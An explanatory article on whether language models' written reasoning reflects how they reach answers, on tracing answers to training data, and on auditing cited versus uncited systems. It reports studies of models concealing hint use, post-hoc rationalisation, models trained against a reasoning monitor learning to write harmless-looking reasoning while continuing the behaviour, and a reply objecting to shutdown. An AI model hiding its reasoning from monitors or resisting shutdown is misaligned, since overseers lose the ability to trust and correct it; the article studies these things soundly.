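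On ARC Easy, the model got nearly every question right without reasoning, and editing its reasoning made almost no difference to its answers. On AQuA, where it was weak without reasoning, its answers depended much more on the reasoning. On LogiQA, though, the reasoning often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy, so it must have made nearly as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right.

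A changed answer is good evidence that the model was using the text. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret because, as with a deleted document, the model may have used the text originally but reached the same answer another way without it. In the mistake test, the model could also have noticed the error and corrected it later in its reasoning, which would be a sign of careful reasoning. The second model produced a plausible mistake only about 80% of the time, so some of the edits may have left the reasoning correct.

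As with edited documents, the answer may change because the edited text is odd rather than because the missing step was important. Barez and colleagues say that telling these two explanations apart is an unsolved problem.

Lanham and colleagues ruled out two other explanations for why reasoning made their model more accurate. When they replaced the reasoning with a row of dots, the model was no more accurate than with no reasoning, so the benefit did not come merely from having more tokens to process. Accuracy stayed about the same when a model reworded the reasoning without seeing the question, so the benefit did not depend on a code hidden in the choice of words.

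Lanham and colleagues also found that, on seven of the eight datasets, reasoning changed the answers of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than those of one with 175 billion. The larger model could probably answer more of the questions without reasoning. The researchers suggest using a less capable model when faithful reasoning is important, though this would usually reduce accuracy.

These figures are weak evidence about the newest models. The chains of thought in 2023 averaged four sentences, whereas the models Young tested typically wrote about 800 to 3,800 tokens per question. Longer reasoning gives a model more opportunity to work something out in writing, but also more room for steps that don't affect the answer.

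### Asking the question both ways

Hints and edited reasoning are artificial, and a model might behave differently with ordinary questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for contradictions between a model's answers to two ordinary questions.

When asked whether the Ajay River in India lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. In one of them, it reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, which implies that the salt flat lies south of the river. But when asked whether it does, the model answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In one response, it argued that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents.

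Either argument might persuade someone who saw only that one. Together, they suggest that the model tended to answer no to this type of question and produced reasons to fit that answer. The researchers call this implicit post-hoc rationalization, and it resembles post-rationalised citation.

The full test used 4,834 pairs of questions, such as whether one film came out later than another and the reverse. Each model answered each question ten times. A pair counted as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

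- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to that whole group of questions leaned towards yes or no by at least 5%.
- The question it got wrong more often was the one whose correct answer went against this leaning.

These are some of the results, for models from 2025 or earlier:

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
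| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning | 0.04% |

The wording of a question might also affect which facts a model recalls, so its reasoning could be faithful to different facts each time. For example, a model might give one release date for a film in one version of the question and another in the reverse version. This could explain about half of the unfaithful pairs in the typical model, where only the facts changed. But in about 18% of the unfaithful pairs, the facts stayed the same and the argument changed, as with the river and the salt flat. Arcuschin and colleagues also found signs of the leaning in the models' internal values before the reasoning began.

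The very low rates in the table don't reliably distinguish between good models. The researchers estimate that about 2% of the questions were still ambiguous after several rounds of filtering. This could account for most of the unfaithful pairs in the best models, though not for the 13% in GPT-4o-mini. Earlier versions of the study, with weaker filtering, reported rates between 3.2% and 19.6%.

A low rate also doesn't show that a model's reasoning is faithful. A model that had memorized all the release dates could answer both questions correctly and attach an irrelevant argument to each. The test would miss this because it only detects reasoning that leads to contradictory answers.

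Allowing more reasoning did not always reduce unfaithfulness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had slightly more unfaithful pairs with a limit of 64,000 reasoning tokens than with 1,024. It was more likely to invent a reason for saying yes or no at the higher limit, whereas it had often declined to answer for lack of information at the lower one.

### Correct answers with faulty steps

The same researchers examined correct solutions to problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition. One problem was to find every positive whole number n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, tried one set of values for n = 2, which failed. It then claimed that a careful examination had ruled out every n from 2 upwards, and gave the correct answer, n = 1. In a separate conversation, the same model judged this step invalid.

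The text mentions an examination it doesn't contain, so it doesn't prove the answer and isn't a plausible account of how the model found it. When the researchers regenerated solutions to problems that had produced such a shortcut, 65% of the new solutions also contained one, compared with 18.8% overall. Reasoning models took these shortcuts less often than ordinary models from the same three companies.

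Barez and colleagues describe a milder case. A model wrongly calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 cm, but then adds 13 cm to the other two sides and gets the right perimeter. The written steps would have given 33 cm, so the model must have got the 13 in a way the text doesn't show. A close reader can see this mismatch, unlike an omitted hint.

### What a model reports afterwards

Researchers can directly check whether a model describes its method accurately only if they know what the method was. In a 2025 study summarised by Barez and colleagues, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They identified groups of internal values that affected the answer and mapped how these influenced one another. Some acted like a lookup table, responding to a number near 36 together with one near 60, while others did calculations needed for the sum.

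When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one. It didn't mention anything like the lookup table, probably because its training text contained many explanations of the school method but did not describe the model's own circuits.

Barez and colleagues list this among the failures of chain-of-thought reasoning, but the model wrote the description after it had answered. The experiment is therefore evidence about explanations that a model gives when asked. A model that wrote out the digits before answering might well use them, and tracing a short sum couldn't show whether it did.

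Another of Lindsey and colleagues' examples concerns reasoning written before the answer. They gave the model a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. It wrote a derivation in which a cosine came to 0.8, which led to 4. A reader would have seen a calculation, but the trace showed that the model had worked backward from the hint and chosen 0.8 to produce 4. This is more direct evidence than a hint test alone can provide, though it comes from selected examples in particular models.

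An explanation can also fail to show why an answer is correct, regardless of what it reveals about the model. Developers often give a model a question with its correct answer, ask it to explain why the answer is right, and then use the explanations to train or evaluate other models. *Can LLMs Reconstruct Why an Answer Is Correct?* (2026) tested this practice on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two sets of questions that require several facts. The explanations frequently failed to match reference reasoning, even on questions the model could answer correctly by itself. Common problems were missing facts, flawed chains of reasoning and irrelevant additions.

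Supplying the supporting evidence made the explanations much more accurate on HotpotQA, but had a weaker and less consistent effect on MuSiQue. Some mismatches may be harmless, since a question can have more than one valid line of reasoning. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model that can give the answer can also give the reasons for it. The study gave the model the answer first, so the explanations were post-rationalisations by design.

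### When the model needs to write its reasoning

Most of the failures so far involve questions that a model could answer, or hints that it could follow, without writing out any reasoning. A model needs no written steps to follow a hint such as "the answer is C", and it may not need any to do a short sum.

On longer problems, a model's written reasoning is likely to include some of the intermediate results that the answer depends on, though it may still omit a great deal. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so a calculation that needs more successive steps than those layers can perform has to continue in the next token. The written text is the main way to carry a result forward. For example, a model that has to multiply two large numbers and then use the product five times will probably write the product.

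METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, gave models questions they couldn't feasibly answer without the clues provided. According to its *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025), when a model needed a chain of thought to use a clue, the chain of thought almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect the clue's use, even without a complete account of the computation.

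This supports a more modest goal than faithfulness, called *monitorability*, which is how well someone reading a model's reasoning can detect what matters about its behaviour, such as its use of a leaked answer. A chain of thought that omits most of the arithmetic is an incomplete account of the computation, but it is still easy to monitor if it mentions the leaked answer. Without that mention, it is hard to monitor even if it describes the arithmetic accurately.

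*Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* compared reasoning models with ordinary ones and found large gaps for some hints. When the hint was information from an unethical source, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 43.8 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 32.8 points higher than DeepSeek-V3. Many models also did not mention misleading hints that failed to change a correct answer. Leaving out a hint was not unfaithful if it had no effect, but a monitor looking for attempts to mislead the model would have missed it.

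METR's result applies to problems that require written reasoning, and a reader can't always tell which ones do. The model may have memorized the answer to a question that looks hard to a person. A reader can check this easily with Lanham and colleagues' test, which asks the model to answer without any written reasoning. If the model is usually right without it, the reasoning text is weak evidence of how the model reached its answer.

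### How training affects the text

Training can also make a model's stated reasoning less informative. Barez and colleagues describe work by Baker and colleagues in which the training reward depended partly on a monitor that read the chain of thought. The models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing the behaviour the monitor was supposed to catch.

Rewarding only correct answers avoids this pressure but doesn't guarantee an informative text. In the 2025 Anthropic study, according to Young, this training made models somewhat more likely to acknowledge hints at first, but the improvement then levelled off. A model rewarded for exploiting hints mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

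Training can also make models acknowledge influences more often. Arcuschin and colleagues cite a method called verbalization fine-tuning, which reduced undetected unfaithfulness from 88% to 6%. Such methods reward a model for mentioning influences that the developers thought to include in training. They are useful if the model then mentions other influences too, but testing it with the same hints used in training can't show that it will.

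### Checking reasoning and checking a source

Like a citation, written reasoning can support an answer without having produced it. The triangle calculation shows that the perimeter is correct even if the model had memorized it. Barez and colleagues conflate soundness with faithfulness when they list sound reasoning among the conditions for a faithful explanation. A chain of thought that accurately records a model's logical error is faithful but unsound.

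A model's statements about its own reasoning can't be checked the way a citation can. A cited page exists independently of the model, so different readers can open it, compare it with the answer and look for other sources that disagree. A sentence such as "I compared the two release dates before deciding" describes a process inside the model, and no outside document records whether that process took place. Asking the model to confirm it only produces more text from the same model. Readers have to rely on experiments like the ones above, which usually estimate how often such statements are wrong and can seldom show whether a particular statement is true.

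Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that chains of thought are better for rejecting unreliable answers than for certifying good ones. If a solution depends on an invalid step, a reader has reason to distrust it without knowing the model's internals. Finding no such step is less informative, especially for simple factual questions, because the text may omit what influenced the answer. A model can name Uganda's capital without writing any reasoning, so its statement that it took the name from a document is much weaker evidence than the document itself.

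## Tracing an answer back to the training data

When a model answers "Kampala" with no document in its prompt, the name must come from its training text in some way. *Training-data attribution* means estimating which training documents contributed to a model's output. It resembles finding the influential document in a prompt, but there may be billions of candidates, and the model was trained on them long before anyone asked the question.

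### Why there is no single source

During training, a program runs the model on a batch of documents, adjusts the model's weights slightly and moves on to the next batch. Documents about Kampala affect many of the same weights as documents about Lima, football or cookery. The finished model contains the combined result of these changes but no record of which document caused each one.

In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) measured how much a single document affects a model. They trained 32 small GPT-2 models from scratch, and in 24 of them they replaced one of the 256 rows in an early batch with a row containing a chosen 194-token passage. Fifty steps later, models trained on one of the two readable passages gave its tokens about 4% more probability on average than models trained on the other. By the end of training, after 9,536 steps, the difference was no longer detectable.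 A small effect might have remained undetected, and a passage shown late or repeatedly might have had a more lasting effect. Still, most facts that a finished model can reproduce probably depend on more than a single exposure to one document.

A model can also infer a fact that no document states. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) looked for the training passages behind a model's answers. For a question about the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Sheltema, the top-ranked passage said that he was born in Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a good guess. When the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top-ranked passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have guessed the city from the name.

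### Resemblance, support and influence

Someone who asks where an answer came from may want to know which training text resembles it, which text states the fact, or which text changed the model's output. Suppose the model writes "The capital of Uganda is Kampala." A web page that appeared once, early in training, may contain that exact sentence but have had no measurable effect on the model. An encyclopedia may state the fact in completely different words. Thousands of news reports that begin "KAMPALA, Uganda" don't state which city is the capital, but together they may have done more than either to make the model write "Kampala".

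### Matching text with OLMoTrace

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built OLMoTrace, a tool that finds exact matches between a model's response and its training data. It works with OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. One of them, OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, was trained on 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

Reading all of this for every response would take far too long, so the tool uses a *suffix array*, an index that lists every position in the training text, sorted as in a dictionary by the words that follow it. All the places where "The capital of Uganda" occurs are next to each other in the list, and a program can find them in about 40 steps by repeatedly halving the search range. If the whole phrase doesn't occur, the longest match for its beginning is at one of the two entries next to where it would have been. The tool therefore needs only one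 search per token of the response to find the longest match starting at that token.

The tool then works through five steps:

1. It finds the longest spans of the response that occur word for word in the training data. A span can't continue past the end of a sentence, and the tool drops any span that lies inside a longer one.
2. It keeps the most unusual spans, about one for every 20 tokens of the response.
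3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each span, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping spans, and merges extracts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard keyword-search formula that rewards shared words, especially rare ones.

The tool measures how unusual a span is by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens in the training data, and a lower product means a more unusual span. Four tokens that each make up one in 100 tokens of the training data give 10⁻⁸, while two that each make up one in a million give 10⁻¹², so the tool would keep the two-token span first even though it is shorter. The search takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical response of 458 tokens. GPT-4o judged 63% of the top-ranked documents relevant to the conversation.

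Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat a match as a cause of the output or as a citation that supports it. In one example, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and the tool found the same words in OLMo's training data. A user still has to open the document to see who wrote it and in what context, since a list of common mistakes could contain the same words. The model might have written the sentence even without the matching documents in its training data.

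Finding no match doesn't prove much either, because the model may have learned the fact from a paraphrase. Exact matching can also easily miss the source of computer code when variables and functions have been renamed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on such code. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contained a changed name. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than another method on a measure of how highly the true source ranked.

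### Influence functions

An *influence function* estimates how a finished model would change if one document had counted slightly more in training, without training the model again. The estimated effect of adding one more copy of a document is

change in loss on q ≈ −(1/N) · ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here q is the question with its answer, z is the training document and N is the number of training documents. The loss, L, is low when the model gives a text a high probability, so a negative result means that another copy of z would make the answer more likely. The gradient ∇L(q) measures how the loss on the answer changes with each weight, and ∇L(z) does the same for the training document. Both gradients are lists of numbers, and the raised T means the formula combines them into a single score.

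H is the *Hessian*, a table with a row and column for every weight, which describes how sharply the average training loss curves. Its inverse, H⁻¹, reduces the effect of weight changes that would quickly make the model worse on its other training documents, because training on those documents would counteract such changes.

In an imaginary model with two weights, the gradient is (1, 1) for the query, (3, 0) for document A and (0, 2) for document B. Multiplying the query's gradient by each document's, weight by weight, and adding the results gives 3 for A and 2 for B. If the training loss curves six times as sharply along the first weight, A's score falls to 3/6, or 0.5, while B's stays at 2, so B becomes the more influential document.

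The Hessian of a model with eight billion weights would be a matrix with 64 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The crudest method leaves it out and compares the gradients directly. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) uses EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and builds its part of the Hessian from two much smaller matrices. Chang and colleagues' TrackStar compresses each gradient to 65,536 numbers and estimates the Hessian from the compressed gradients. It also scales every gradient to the same length, so that documents with unusually large gradients don't dominate the ranking.

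Grosse and colleagues were the first to apply influence functions to models with up to 52 billion weights. They found that influence was unevenly distributed but spread over many documents, which suggests that typical outputs don't come from memorizing a handful of them. In larger models, the influential passages were closer to the output in meaning and shared less of its wording. For example, the researchers traced a reply in which an AI assistant objected to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the top passages shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the reply but were about unrelated subjects. For the largest model, the top passages included a scene from a novel in which a computer named Hal talks with the crew that is about to leave it.

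Word order also mattered, since a passage had significant influence only if the words related to the prompt came before those related to the answer. For the prompt "The capital of Uganda is", a document that says "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" might therefore score close to zero, even though it states the fact.

These findings depend on estimates with known weaknesses. The formula assumes that training ended at the lowest possible loss, but developers usually stop earlier. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that influence functions poorly predict the result of retraining a neural network. They describe the estimates as the effect of a small adjustment that keeps the model close to its current weights and outputs. They also searched only part of the training data and used only the weights in the feed-forward blocks.

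Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly on most of the tasks they tested. They attributed this to approximation errors and uncertainty about whether training had converged. More fundamentally, they argued that a change in a model's weights doesn't necessarily correspond to a change in its behaviour.

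### Testing the estimates by retraining

The obvious test is to remove the documents that a method ranks highest, train the model again and see whether the answer changes. Retraining takes so much computation that researchers have done this mostly with small models or few examples. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) used a model with 67 million weights. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) retrained from scratch for only four test samples.

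Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, instead started by removing every sentence with a certain property from the training data, such as sentences that link Warsaw with Poland or use words like "himself". They then trained one small model on all the data and another on what was left. If only the first model preferred the right sentence in a test, it had presumably learned the property from the removed sentences, so a good influence method should rank those sentences highly.

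On average, the three methods tested found relevant sentences, but these often lacked the property. How often they lacked it, and how they were relevant, depended on the method, the model's size and the property. The models were trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens, about a thousandth of OLMo's training data.

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a model invented facts so that they would know which documents it had learned each fact from. For instance, one set of documents taught it that a made-up function always returns a certain value. A method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when one document stated each fact, but less than 10% when 50 did. EK-FAC's share fell from 70% to 45%. BM25 did well throughout because the functions' unusual names appeared in both the questions and the documents.

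Some fall in the scores is correct because, as with repeated facts in a prompt, removing one of the 50 documents will change little. But repetition doesn't explain why documents about other facts should rank higher. Yu and colleagues traced this to the way the methods calculate a document's score. Usually only a few words in a document state the fact, and averaging over all its words hides their effect. The usual loss also gives little weight to words the model already predicts well:

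gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds

where p is the probability that the model gives to the word. At p = 0.99, the usual loss shrinks the gradient to a hundredth of its log-odds version, so the words that state a well-learned fact almost disappear from the score. When the researchers used log-odds and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document, EK-FAC found nearly all the right documents for the invented functions.

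They also retrained models on FTRACE-TREX, a benchmark that teaches a model facts from a set of abstracts. As *TRAK* (2023) explains, it tests only facts that the model gets right after this extra training and got wrong before it. Yu and colleagues removed the abstracts that each method ranked highest and measured how far accuracy fell. A larger fall means that the method had found abstracts the model needed:

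| Method | Fall in accuracy, original version | Fall in accuracy, improved version |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 30% | 46% |
| TRAK | 8% | 40% |
| Direct comparison of gradients | 7% | 23% |

These are the results for the largest removal, averaged over eight retrained models. They are good evidence that the improved scores identify text that matters. But the model had learned these facts recently, from a known and fairly small set of abstracts. Tracing a fact the model learned in its original training is harder, because the relevant text may be anywhere in trillions of tokens.

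### When influential text does not state the fact

Chang and colleagues trained a model with eight billion weights and searched all 365 million passages of its training data for the sources of 5,415 facts. They compared TrackStar with BM25 and with Gecko, which compares texts by meaning. To estimate influence, they gave the finished model one more training step on a retrieved passage and measured how much more likely the answer became:

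| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

Keyword search was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but the passages TrackStar found changed the model more. In a similar test on Wikipedia sentences, even those known to state the fact raised the answer's probability less than those TrackStar retrieved.

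A passage can influence an answer without stating the fact, partly because it can make that answer more likely in general. Text that often mentions New York may make the model more likely to name New York whenever someone asks for a city. For facts whose two names occurred together in 100 to 1,000 passages, nearly 40% of the passages TrackStar ranked highest stated the fact, and about as many matched only part of it, such as one of the names.

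Very common facts are difficult to trace for another reason. The model learns them early, so their gradients have nearly vanished by the end of training, as the factor 1 − p would predict. For the answer that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany, the top passage was about the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. Other results were just mistakes, such as the top passage for the founding of Cadillac in Detroit, which was an announcement for a podcast about games and comics.

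The measure of influence also favours TrackStar, because one extra training step moves the weights along the passage's gradient, and TrackStar ranks passages by nearly the same quantity. If a model already reproduces a fact, training it again on a passage containing that fact also improves it little, even if the passage was the original source of the fact. Removing the passages and retraining would have been a fairer test, but it would have taken far too much computation for a model of this size.

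The gap between the two kinds of text narrowed as models grew larger and trained for longer, because TrackStar then found more passages that state the fact. Even so, a reader who wants to check an answer would do better with a keyword search. Influence scores are more useful to a developer who wants to know why the model gave a wrong answer. For 28.5% of the answers marked wrong, TrackStar found a passage that supported the model's answer, and many of these answers were acceptable. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor when the reference answer was "comedian".

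### Training a model to name its sources

Developers can also teach a model to name documents from memory. Huang, Chen and colleagues (*Cite Pretrain*, 2025) gave Qwen models further training on a collection of Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and invented documents, each with a unique title. They then trained the models to answer questions and cite these titles without looking anything up. While a model wrote a citation, the software allowed only titles from the collection, so the model could cite the wrong document but couldn't make up a title.

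The simple version, *passive indexing*, puts the title at the end of each document and relies on the model to connect it to the text. *Active indexing* adds exercises written by other language models. Some are questions about the contents of a named document, which teach the model to go from the title to the fact. Others combine extracts from several documents into an answer with citations, which teaches it to go from the fact to the title. The exercises came to 2.75 billion tokens, about seven times the size of the original collection.

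These are the results for citation precision, mostly for a Qwen model with seven billion weights:

| Source of the questions | No indexing | Passive indexing | Active indexing | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.0% | 24.1% | 30.9% | 23.0% |
| Web pages | 5.9% | 8.9% | 29.3% | 0.0% |
| Scientific papers | 0.6% | 2.4% | 32.6% | 0.0% |
| Invented documents | 0.9% | 2.4% | 24.4% | Not tested |

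Active indexing clearly helped, but 67% to 76% of the citations still failed. For papers and invented documents, a citation counted as correct only if it named the expected document, so some of the failed citations may have named acceptable sources. GPT-4.1 gave far more accurate answers than the Qwen models, but its zero in the web page row shows little about its memory, because it had no training on this collection and a language model had made up many of the page titles. The Wikipedia scores were fairly high even without indexing, probably because a model can often guess that an article about Kampala is titled "Kampala".

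Huang and colleagues used the invented documents to test where the errors arose. The model with active indexing named the right title 95.2% of the time when it saw the full document, 72.8% when it saw part of it, and 54.2% when it saw only the question and its own answer. It had evidently memorized nearly all the titles, but often couldn't connect a fact to the right title. Repeating the passive training raised accuracy at naming the title of a full document from 27.0% to 74.6%, but slightly lowered accuracy at naming the source of the model's own answers, from 7.8% to 6.0%.

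These scores measure whether the cited document supports a fact, but they don't show that the model learned the fact from that document. Qwen's earlier training data probably included many of the Wikipedia facts in other documents, so its citations for them could be post-rationalised. The invented documents are better evidence, because the model could have learned their contents only from those documents or from the exercises about them.

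Citing from memory worked better than citing retrieved documents when the search results were poor, and worse when they were good. Systems that combined the two generally did best.

### Citing documents and memory together

*Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach to combining retrieved documents with a model's parametric memory. In its format, called RAEL, the model first reviews both, then lists its references and writes an answer that cites them. A reference can be an exact extract from a document or a statement from parametric memory with a confidence score.

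In one example, the model has to name the capital of the country where the Treaty on European Union was signed. A retrieved document says the treaty was signed in Maastricht, in the Netherlands, but doesn't name the capital. The model cites the document for the country. It cites its own statement for the capital, "The capital of the Netherlands is Amsterdam", with a confidence of 0.8.

To teach the model to give these confidence scores, Shen and colleagues had it write several short texts about each training question and counted how many contained the right answer. If four out of five did, the confidence would be 0.8. They judged the scores by comparing confidence with accuracy, so if a model gives 100 statements a confidence of 0.8 and only 70 are true, the gap is 0.1. They report considerable improvements on all their measures, including this gap, for models trained with their method.

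The format shows readers which part of an answer is backed by a document and which part they need to check elsewhere. But a reference written from memory doesn't identify a training document. Because the model writes both the reference and the answer, a high score for citation support also means little here.

### What these methods require

Matching text and estimating influence both require the training data. OLMo meets this condition because its developers publish both the weights and the data. So do the small models that Sindlinger and colleagues released, most of which were trained on a public collection called Common Corpus. Open weights are not enough. Anyone can download Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models, but the companies haven't published all the training text.

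Storage and computing power are the next obstacle. OLMoTrace keeps its index on 40 terabytes of disks and runs on an ordinary server without graphics processors. TrackStar needed 87 terabytes for the compressed gradients of 365 million passages. At the same rate, OLMo's 3.2 billion documents would need about 750 terabytes. Calculating the gradients for those documents would take roughly as much computing as training the model on all of the data once more.

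A traced document is also of little use unless people can find it again. OLMoTrace can give the web address for most documents from the first stage of training, but the page may have changed or disappeared since then. Huang and colleagues had to merge near-identical documents and invent titles for many web pages before a model could learn to cite them. Their method has to be part of the training, so it can't reveal the sources of a finished model.

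People who use a closed model through a website or a paid interface don't have its weights or training data, so they can't apply any of these methods. Searching the web for the model's wording is a poor substitute, because a matching page may not have been in the training data, and the text the model learned from may no longer be online. The company that trained the model could build an index like OLMoTrace's for its own data and let users search it.

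## Auditing a system that cites and one that does not

Suppose system A gives no sources and gets 5% of its answers wrong, while system B gets 10% wrong but cites a source for every answer. Citations barely help an auditor who wants to know how often each system is wrong. They can make it much easier for a reader to check a single answer, provided that the sources support the answer and the reader opens them.

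### Estimating an error rate

To estimate an error rate, an auditor grades a random sample of answers against known correct ones. The sample size is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

where p is the expected error rate and m is the margin of error. The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, which means that about 95 of every 100 such samples would give a range containing the true rate. For an error rate of 5% and a margin of two percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.0475 / 0.0004, or about 456. An auditor who found 23 errors in 456 of A's answers could report an error rate of 5%, give or take two points. The same margin for B takes about 864 answers, because a rate of 10% varies more from sample to sample. Halving the margin requires four times as many answers.

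The formula is the same whether or not a system cites, and in both cases the auditor needs to get the correct answers independently of the system. Using B's cited pages as the answer key would save time, but the auditor would then mark B correct whenever it had copied a false statement from a page.

An auditor who only wants to know which system is better needs about 430 answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 5% and 10%. Giving both systems the same questions can reduce this number, though not if their errors are unrelated. Roughly 150 questions are enough if the worse system gets wrong everything the better one does.

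One overall rate can also hide large differences between subjects. To report medicine and law separately with the same margin of error, the auditor needs a full sample for each.

### The break-even point

Suppose readers check a share q of B's answers, and a check catches a wrong answer with probability d. The share of answers that readers wrongly accept is then

10% × (1 − qd)

This equals A's 5% when qd is 0.5. These are the results for some other values:

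| Share of B's answers checked (q) | Errors left if d = 0.5 | Errors left if d = 0.75 | Errors left if d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5% | 9.3% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 7.5% | 6.3% | 5.5% |
| 80% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 2.8% |
| 100% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 1.0% |

If readers check fewer than half of B's answers at random, B can't match A even if every check is perfect. In general, qd must be at least 1 minus the ratio of A's error rate to B's, so the requirement is lower when the systems are closer in accuracy. If B erred on only 6% of answers, a qd of one sixth would be enough.

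Readers could do better than the table suggests if they checked the answers most likely to be wrong. A reader who checks only 30% of B's answers, but includes 70% of the wrong ones among them, needs a d of just over 0.7. This depends on wrong answers looking doubtful, and fluent ones often don't.

Zhu and colleagues had little success using a model's confidence to flag its uncertain answers. They ranked answers by confidence and rewrote the explanations of the least confident ones to sound unsure. This typically raised their verifiability score by less than 0.02, and the best results usually came from rewriting all the explanations or none. The models' confidence was evidently a poor guide to which answers needed checking.

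The cited pages also limit d. A reader can find an error by checking a cited page only if the page contradicts the answer or fails to support it. If 30% of B's errors came from pages that were wrong, even a reader who checked every citation perfectly would catch only 70% of them.

### How often readers open the sources

People rarely open the sources in Google's AI Overviews. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analyzed the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18% of their searches produced an overview, and they clicked a cited source in about 1% of visits to those pages. At that rate, B's readers would still accept wrong answers at least 9.9% of the time.

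The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the researchers counted only the first three links in each overview and collected the overviews in April, by which time some may have changed. People also clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. Some people who clicked a result on a page with an overview may have been checking the overview.

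Most searches probably don't matter enough for anyone to check, but one small study suggests that being asked to judge accuracy doesn't by itself make people open sources. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) had 12 students judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. Although they were explicitly told to judge accuracy, the students seldom used the references. They used ChatGPT's the most, hovering over about 22% and clicking about 12%. Their satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for some systems with poor references. Twelve students are too few to give a reliable rate.

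The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 4% of respondents in 27 countries and territories always or often click through from a chatbot to a news source, compared with 19% for search engines. Those percentages include people who don't use chatbots for news. Only 9% of respondents do, so about four in nine of those users always or often click through. People may overstate how often they click, and someone who "often" clicks might still check only a minority of answers.

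People also click for reasons other than checking. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* reports that 44% of chatbot users who click through do so to verify facts and 43% to check the source. The Reuters Institute reports that 51% want more detail.

Readers may even open more sources when an answer is good. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) found an average click-through rate of 5.5% for reports that a language model rated as high quality and 3.8% for those it rated as low quality. Researchers presumably open papers to read them as well as to verify a claim. But if B showed the same pattern, readers would check its wrong answers less often than its right ones, and the overall q would make B look safer than it is.

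### Citations and trust

Citations can make readers more confident in an answer even if they don't open them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. ChatGPT wrote the answers, which appeared with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations taken from other people's questions instead of their own.

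The site found its valid citations by searching Google for the finished answer, so all of them were post-rationalised by design. People still trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but they trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one.

Participants checked the citations on 193 of 1,976 answers, or 9.8%. A check meant moving the mouse over a citation to see its web address, so participants probably read the cited pages for even fewer answers. About 42% of the people who saw citations checked at least one.

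The paper's abstract states that citations raised trust even when they were random, but the published tests don't establish this. Random citations earned less trust than valid ones. The only direct comparison with uncited answers used random citations that participants had checked. Trust averaged 7.55 for those answers and 7.73 for the uncited ones, which wasn't a significant difference. Random citations may have raised trust among people who didn't check them, but the paper reports no separate test of that group.

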